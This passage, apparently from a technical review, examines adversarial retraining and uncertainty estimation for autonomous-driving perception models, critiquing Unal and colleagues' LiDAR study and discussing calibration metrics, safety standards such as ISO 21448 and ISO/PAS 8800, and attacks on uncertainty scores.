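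The researchers could easily have run a control with more ordinary data, because they had left 90% of the dataset unused. They seem to have enlarged the training set by 30%, though their description of the budget is unclear, and could have taken the same number of labelled objects from the unused part. For rare classes, new examples of animals or emergency vehicles might have helped more than altered versions of those already in the training set.

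The test used objects that were already cropped, so the result is weak evidence about missed objects and false detections. A test of a complete detector would measure both and show whether the altered points made the background harder to interpret.

The experiment shows that a developer can run the full loop on real LiDAR objects. Adding the altered objects raised accuracy in 12 of 16 settings on one network, and accuracy also rose on a second network with a very different design. These results are a reason to try the method, but they don't show that uncertainty guidance caused the gain. A developer who repeats the experiment should expect a gain closer to 4 points than to 12.

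Repeating the experiment with the missing controls would require few resources, since the dataset is public and the dense network is tiny. There doesn't appear to be a published repetition or a follow-up by the same group, though one would be easy to miss. A university research portal lists 12 citations for Unal and colleagues' paper. They planned to use density estimates to move training objects into regions where examples are sparse.

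### Attacking the retrained model

Unal and colleagues describe adversarial training as protection against one specific type of perturbation, but they conclude that the retrained models will be secure against adversarial attacks. Their software included CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, yet they report no test with a named attack from it. To support a claim about attacks in general, they would need to test the models on at least one attack not used in retraining.

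The evaluation also needs adaptive attacks, which are fitted to the retrained model, because stored hard inputs only reveal the original model's weaknesses. The developer therefore has to repeat each search against the new weights, starting from the unaltered test objects.

If an attack fails, several checks help to distinguish a robust model from a poor search:

1. Increase the number of search steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling.
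2. Increase the budget. Accuracy should never rise, and with an absurdly large budget it should fall to almost zero.
3. Compare a gradient attack with one that uses only the model's outputs. If the second does more damage, the gradients are misleading the first.
4. If the model uses dropout while driving, average the gradient over many passes. Otherwise the search follows the noise of a single pass.
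5. Try inputs made to mislead a different model.

The last check takes little effort because the developer can reuse the same inputs for every version. It can still be a hard test. In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered inputs to mislead the detector DAL and found that they also significantly harmed BEVFusion, which has a very different design. If inputs made for another model harm the retrained model more than a direct attack does, the direct attack needs improvement.

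A robustness test should combine the results of several attacks object by object. Suppose two attacks each cause errors on 20% of the objects. Reporting them separately suggests that the model is robust on 80% of objects. But if the attacks succeed on different objects, the model withstands both on only 60%, and an attacker can choose whichever attack works. One of the attacks should search for confident errors, because an uncertainty-guided search can miss them, and a test that only repeated that search would miss them too.

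An attack budget should have the same physical meaning for every model. If points can shift by up to 5 centimetres for one model but by up to 5% of the object's length for another, the models' scores aren't comparable. Test inputs should also pass the sensor and label checks, or the retrained model may be marked wrong for failing to recognise a cyclist that no longer looks like one.

### Results by class and distance

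An overall score can rise while the most dangerous errors become more common. In this invented test, the model classifies cars and pedestrians.

| Group | Objects | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9,000 | 8,100 (90%) | 8,370 (93%) |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | 200 | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) |
| Pedestrians further away | 800 | 480 (60%) | 496 (62%) |
| All | 10,000 | 8,770 (87.7%) | 9,046 (90.5%) |

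Overall accuracy rises by 2.8 points, and accuracy on all pedestrians rises from 67.0% to 67.6%. But errors on nearby pedestrians, whom the car has the least time to avoid, double from 10 to 20. A table broken down only by class would not show this, so the developer needs to break down the results by both class and distance.

Distance also affects how severe a given attack is. Deleting ten points barely changes a nearby pedestrian with 420 points but removes over a third of a distant one with 26. For each distance band, the developer should therefore report the number of points per object as well as accuracy. For a detector, the developer should list recall and false detections separately, because retraining could raise recall simply by making the detector report more boxes.

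Small groups need many more test objects than a random sample provides. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that the error rate on nearby pedestrians is below 1%, the model has to get all of about 300 independent examples right. Fifty frames of the same person count as little more than one example. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, since with 50 groups a few will look better or worse by chance.

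### What the safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of this evidence. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but doesn't recognise a pedestrian in fog. In the introduction, ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the possible causes and notes that such causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

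ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The procedure for generating hard inputs fits both. A search can turn an unknown weakness, such as trouble with a certain density of fog at a certain distance, into a known one that developers can retest after every change. But it covers only the alterations the program can make, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the remaining unknown risk is small. The standard's examples of suitable tests include long-term driving and deliberately injecting conditions that might trigger a hazard.

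ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its overview of related standards lists attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses under ISO/SAE 21434. A test with natural fog therefore supports a different safety claim from a test with a maliciously shaped object, even if the same program generated both.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic faults, to AI components. It sets no minimum accuracy. According to its introduction, AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for detailed requirements, so the document calls for a project-specific assurance argument, which is a structured explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. It has clauses on verifying and validating datasets, testing AI components, virtual and physical tests, and validating and approving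 a model again after retraining. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. ISO 21448 has had the same status since October 2025, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute.

In practice, the argument has to connect a hazard to a number. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) finds the same structure behind ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and several similar documents: hazards, requirements derived from them, metrics, and evidence that someone can trace back. For a retrained detector, the chain might look like this:

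- Hazard: the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in fog.
- Requirement: the detector finds pedestrians within 30 metres at fog densities up to 0.03 per metre.
- Metric: the share of pedestrians missed in at least three consecutive frames.
- Evidence: results on separate drives, with the versions of the data, the model and the fog simulation.

Setting the limit for the metric is the difficult part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption doesn't hold for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. A gain of 12 points in average accuracy can't support a safety argument until someone has worked out which errors lead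 to which hazards, and how often.

### Accepting or rejecting a retrained model

Failing some checks disqualifies the model, while failing others only limits what the developer can claim about it. The developer should set the limits before the final test.

| Check | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The developer split the data by drive before oversampling or generating inputs, and no test object has a copy in the training set | Discard the scores and repeat the test |
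| The final test data played no part in choosing weights, settings or the moment to stop training | Score the model again on new data |
| Accuracy or mAP on clean data has fallen by no more than the agreed limit | Reject the model |
| Nearby pedestrians, cyclists and other critical groups have not got worse | Reject the model, even if the overall score rose |
| The model meets the error limits derived from the hazards | Reject the model for use on the road |
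| It withstands fresh attacks, including a held-out one | Claim robustness only against the alterations it withstood |
| It has improved on real recordings of bad weather or sensor faults | Make no claim about natural disturbances |
| Over several seeds, it beats the versions with random noise and with ordinary data | Keep the model if it passed the other checks, but use the cheaper method next time |

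## Testing whether the model's uncertainty became more useful

In a paper, "lower uncertainty" after retraining may mean that the average uncertainty score fell, or that the score now better distinguishes wrong predictions from correct ones. Only a score that distinguishes them helps a car decide when to slow down or rely on another sensor. *An Optimized Uncertainty-Aware Training Framework for Neural Networks* (Tabarisaadi, Khosravi and colleagues) describes the ideal as low uncertainty for correct predictions and high uncertainty for incorrect ones. An average over all predictions can't show how close a model comes to this ideal.

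In this invented test, a model classifies the same 100 objects before and after retraining.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30, each with uncertainty 0.6 | 25, each with uncertainty 0.2 |
| Correct answers | 70, each with uncertainty 0.3 | 75, each with uncertainty 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Mean uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The new model's uncertainty no longer separates errors from correct answers, even though accuracy rose by 5 points and mean uncertainty fell by about half. With the old model, a car that slowed down whenever uncertainty exceeded 0.45 would have slowed for all 30 errors and for no correct answers. The new model gives every object the same score, so any threshold flags either all 100 objects or none.

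### Calibration, error detection and risk

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a program sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the uncertainty in the example is 1 minus the highest class probability. Before retraining, the errors had a confidence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0, and the correct answers had a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 1, so the ECE was 0.3 · 0.4 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.33. After retraining, all predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and 75% are right, so the ECE is 0.05. Calibration improved, but the uncertainty became useless for finding errors. A model can reach an ECE of 0 by giving every object the same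 confidence, if that confidence equals the model's accuracy.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the absolute value and subtracts accuracy from confidence. In the example, this signed error changes from −0.09 to +0.05, so the model went from underconfident to overconfident. (The paper's text gives the signs the opposite meaning, which contradicts its printed formula.) Because opposite gaps in different bins can cancel out in the signed error, a developer needs both it and ECE.

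For error detection, the AUROC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC for corrupted images is a different test.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the car ignores more of its least certain predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) defines coverage as the share of predictions the user accepts, and risk as the error rate among those. One of the paper's networks misclassified about 5% of all CIFAR-10 test images, but only about 0.5% of the 80% it was most sure of. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In the invented example, the risk at 70% coverage rises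 from 0 to 25%, and the AURC rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A score that ranks predictions at random has, on average, an AURC equal to the overall error rate, which serves as a baseline.

AUROC can fall even though retraining has improved the model, if retraining corrects the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 100 predictions, 20 with an uncertainty of 0.6 and 10 with 0.2, and gives all correct predictions 0.2. Retraining corrects the 20 uncertain errors and lowers their uncertainty to 0.2. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.5, because the remaining errors have the same uncertainty as the correct predictions. But if the car accepts predictions with an uncertainty below 0.4, it accepted 80 predictions with 10 errors before retraining and accepts 100 with 10 errors afterward. At the car's own threshold, coverage therefore rises from 80% to 100%, and risk falls from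 12.5% to 10%.

### Applying the measures to detectors

For a detector, each reported box counts as one prediction and is correct if it matches a real object of the same class. ECE compares the confidence in each bin with the share of its boxes that are correct. AUROC measures whether false detections have higher uncertainty than true ones, and risk is the share of false detections among the accepted boxes. All three depend on the matching rule, so the old and new detectors need the same one. Uncertainty about position needs a separate check, such as how often the true position falls inside the predicted range.

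These measures all leave out missed objects, because a missed object has no box and therefore no score. Suppose a street has 100 pedestrians. The old detector finds 80 of them and reports 10 false ones, while the retrained one finds 60 and reports 2 false ones. The share of detections that are false falls from 11% to 3%, and calibration and AUROC may improve too, but the number of missed pedestrians doubles from 20 to 40.

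One remedy is to replace coverage with recall, counting only the accepted boxes. Another is to add each missed object to the list as an error with zero uncertainty, since the car gets no warning about it. Models that predict the contents of fixed cubes around the car avoid part of the problem, because even a cube the model wrongly labels as empty has an uncertainty score.

Average uncertainty can also change with the boxes included. *ObjectTransforms* reported up to 20% less variance after retraining among detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. If the retrained detector reports different boxes above that threshold, part of the drop may come from averaging over different boxes. Comparing only objects that both versions found removes this effect but leaves out those that only one version found.

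### The drop reported by Unal and colleagues

Unal and colleagues claim a "notable drop in the uncertainty of the decisions" in their abstract and give its size as 0.25 in their conclusion. The evidence is a bar chart of average uncertainty, with bars labelled train, test, adversarial train and adversarial test. In the accepted manuscript, the values on the chart's vertical axis run from 1.45 to 1.75.

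These values don't fit variance, the measure the paper names. The variance of a single probability can't exceed 0.25, and the sum of the variances over nine classes can't exceed 0.89 if the probabilities add up to 1. The paper calls the output layer softmax in one place and sigmoid in another, and nine independent sigmoid outputs could have a summed variance of up to 2.25. But to reach 1.45, each output would need a standard deviation of about 0.4 between passes, which is hard to believe for a network with 9% dropout. The chart probably shows predictive entropy, which fits much better because it can reach 2.20 nats for nine classes.

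The two scores can fall for different reasons. Variance falls when the dropout passes agree more, which suggests less model uncertainty. Entropy falls whenever the network concentrates its probability on fewer classes, including wrong ones, and longer training on the same labels can be enough to cause this. It is unclear which kind of uncertainty the researchers wanted to reduce, because the paper describes its focus as data uncertainty in one paragraph and model uncertainty in another.

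If all bars lie within the range printed on the axis, a drop of 0.25 must start between 1.70 and 1.75, so it is a fall of about 15%. The drop looks larger on the chart because the axis doesn't start at zero. For example, a bar that fell from 1.72 to 1.47 would lose over 90% of its height above the 1.45 mark.

If the values are entropies in nats, they also suggest that the network was underconfident both before and after retraining. With nine classes, an average entropy of 1.70 means that the highest probability averaged at most about 0.52, but the original network was right on about 62% of the objects. After retraining, the average entropy was 1.45, which limits that average to 0.62, and the network was right on 73%. If the chart and the accuracies describe the same objects, confidence was too low by roughly 10 points or more both times. Some drop in entropy would then be appropriate because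 accuracy rose, but it wouldn't show whether the retrained network is more uncertain about the objects it gets wrong than about those it gets right.

It is also unclear which network produced which bar. The chart's title describes a comparison before and after retraining, but the labels name datasets. If the first two bars show the original network on unaltered objects and the last two show the retrained network on altered ones, both the network and the data changed between the pairs. A clear test would run both networks on both kinds of objects and list the average uncertainty separately for errors and correct answers. Unal and colleagues report neither this split nor any measure of calibration or error detection.

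A drop in uncertainty on altered objects would be unsurprising. During retraining, each altered object has a single class label, so the network lowers its loss by concentrating probability on that class. The network can become more confident on the kind of noise in the training data without its uncertainty becoming a better indicator of its mistakes on other inputs.

The search can also produce a drop in measured uncertainty, because it selects inputs with high scores and dropout makes each measurement noisy. Suppose 100 altered versions of an object all have a true uncertainty of 1.60, and each measurement varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 measurements will be about 1.73 on average. Measuring that version again gives about 1.60, so uncertainty seems to fall by 0.13 without any retraining. To rule this out, the developer can rescore the selected objects with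 the original network and new dropout passes, and use those scores as the baseline.

### How adversarial training changes calibration

Adversarial training with fresh attacks should make a model less certain, according to the theory of Ledda and colleagues. They consider two classes and unlimited training data. If an object with given features belongs to class A with probability z, ordinary training teaches the model to answer z. Now let an attacker shift the answer by up to β in the harmful direction. The average loss for such objects becomes

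−z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β)

where α is the model's answer without an attack. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best answer is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. The model gives up some confidence so that it loses less when an attack succeeds.

This is the opposite of the drop Unal and colleagues report. Both results can be true, since they stored their altered objects, while the theory assumes the attacker adapts to every change in the weights. The theory also treats β as fixed, although training is supposed to make attacks weaker. Still, it suggests that lower uncertainty is a poor sign of robustness, because higher uncertainty may be correct for a model that resists attacks.

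Measurements on real networks conflict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 image classifiers on ImageNet, including 11 adversarially trained models with normally trained counterparts.

| Average over 11 models | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Share of that accuracy kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
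| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The calibration error rose slightly, but the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.2). Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between calibration and robustness to attacks. The calibration errors look tiny because they combine the expected calibration error (ECE) with a second measure, so readers can't compare them with an ordinary ECE.

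In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues found better calibration in adversarially trained ResNets, a common family of image networks. Hesse and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such relationships used fewer and older models, which can lead to contradictory findings. The effect may depend on the models compared. One plausible reason is that lowering confidence helps a network that is far too confident but harms one that is already well calibrated. A developer should measure whether the model is overconfident or underconfident before retraining it.

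*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) gives a reason why robustness could help calibration. It proves that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[e^(−m)]

where K is the number of classes, E is the average over inputs, and m is the robust margin, meaning the smallest lead of the correct class over its rivals within the perturbation budget. Large margins on training points alone aren't enough, since they may vanish a short distance away. The paper therefore trains the network to give similar answers to clean and attacked versions of an input.

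The bound is only informative for very accurate models. Each error has a negative margin and adds at least 1 to the sum that is averaged. For a nine-class model that is wrong on 27% of objects, like the retrained network of Unal and colleagues, the right-hand side is at least 8 · 0.27 ≈ 2.2. ECE cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not constrain the ECE of such a model. The bound also concerns calibration, not error detection.

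### Attacks that change only the uncertainty

An attacker can make the uncertainty score useless without changing any predicted class. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that lower uncertainty, so that a system accepts wrong predictions, from attacks that raise it, so that the system rejects correct ones. The first kind could keep a car from slowing down when it should, and the second could make it brake unnecessarily.

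Galil and El-Yaniv's program computes how each pixel affects the model's confidence in its predicted class. It then changes the pixels to lower the confidence if the prediction is correct and raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the change would flip the predicted class, the program halves the change and tries again. For the results below, each pixel value could change by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one brightness level in an ordinary image. The attacker had no access to the model's parameters and used other networks to find the change.

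| Model and score (ImageNet) | AURC, no attack | AURC, attack | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.240 |
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.223 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.282 |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.282 |
| Five ResNet50s, attack from other designs | 0.064 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
| Five ResNet50s, attack from other ResNet50s | 0.064 | 0.279 | 0.224 |

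The last column gives the models' error rate, which equals the AURC of a random ranking. For the single ResNet50, the attack made the AURC worse than random, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The attack was strongest there partly because it used ten other ResNet50s to find the change. Dropout and ensembles reduced the damage only somewhat, and going from 10 to 30 dropout passes made almost no difference.

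The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, and that would be difficult on the road. A developer testing a retrained classifier has the labels, so the attack is quick to add to the test. The experiments used photographs with one label each, so they don't show how a driving detector would respond.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training protects the uncertainty score. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant protection in their test. Ledda and colleagues conclude from their theory and from 23 robust classifiers that it does help. They measure the range of entropy an attacker can reach for each image, and argue that a model whose answers are hard to flip is also hard to push to maximum entropy. But a smaller range doesn't necessarily keep the entropy of errors above that of correct answers. Suppose an ordinary model gives correct answers an entropy of 0.1 and errors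 1.0, and an attack can shift each by 0.4. The attack raises correct answers to 0.5 and lowers errors to 0.6, so errors still have higher entropy. If a robust model gives 0.6 and 0.9, a shift of only 0.2 produces 0.8 and 0.7, so correct answers end up with higher entropy than errors.

Newer work also suggests that training a model against ordinary attacks can leave its uncertainty estimates vulnerable. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks aimed at entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that had seemed robust to standard attacks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that small changes to handwritten digits shifted a Bayesian network's uncertainty enough to undermine its use for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

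Even attacks aimed at the predicted class can raise or lower uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) ran three strong attacks on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, on 16 datasets, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. On most datasets, accuracy and entropy fell together, so the model became more confident as it made more errors. Adversarial fine-tuning with an added uncertainty term reduced this effect. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) shows examples in which attacks raised a dropout classifier's uncertainty well above the 0.222 it had on the clean image. These examples are individual images, so they are weaker evidence than the results on 16 datasets.

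The model's supplier can also manipulate its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that a supplier can build a network that reports artificially low confidence on chosen kinds of input but still labels them correctly. A developer who buys a perception model could look for this by checking calibration separately for each type of object and scene. The affected types should show high accuracy with low confidence.

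### A vehicle that acts on its uncertainty

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) connected perception uncertainty to steering and braking in an early study, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*. They modified OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The attack they addressed was a patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt to people but shifts the lane lines the network detects, which could push a car out of its lane within a second.

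They had noticed that the network's confidence dropped sharply as the car approached the patch but stayed fairly stable in normal driving. Their system uses this drop as a trigger:

1. The network predicts the lane lines, a confidence score, and a variance for each of 192 points on the lines, which captures data uncertainty.
2. Twenty dropout passes give a second variance for model uncertainty, and the program adds the two.
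3. If confidence falls below a threshold, the program takes the most confident prediction from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds.
4. It adjusts the lane lines according to the uncertainty and gives the less certain line less weight when it plans the path.
5. The car brakes, and the steering controller uses the adjusted lines.

Two lines of the published pseudocode need correcting. One uses the original OpenPilot path when confidence is low, although the text describes the reverse. The other takes the smaller of the reduced speed and the minimum speed when it should take the larger, so the car could slow below the minimum.

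In a driving simulator at 20 metres per second, the patches moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original system and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one. The reduction was between 55% and 91%, depending on the patch. On recorded highway images, where the program couldn't change the car's speed, the reduction was about 67%, so braking doesn't explain the whole benefit.

Jiao and colleagues designed the patches to move the car and didn't try to keep the network's confidence high. An attacker who did both might never set off the trigger. The study shows what a car can do with a useful score, but it can't show whether retraining makes a score more useful, because the researchers didn't retrain the perception model on the attacked images.

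Retraining can disable a trigger that relies on a fixed uncertainty threshold, even if the ranking of the predictions doesn't change. Suppose errors had an uncertainty of 0.6 and correct answers 0.3, and retraining halves both. The AUROC is still 1, but a car with the old threshold of 0.45 no longer reacts to any error. The developer therefore has to reset the threshold on validation data, then measure both missed errors and false alarms. At 20 frames per second, a threshold that flags just 1% of correct frames would cause a false alarm every five seconds on average.
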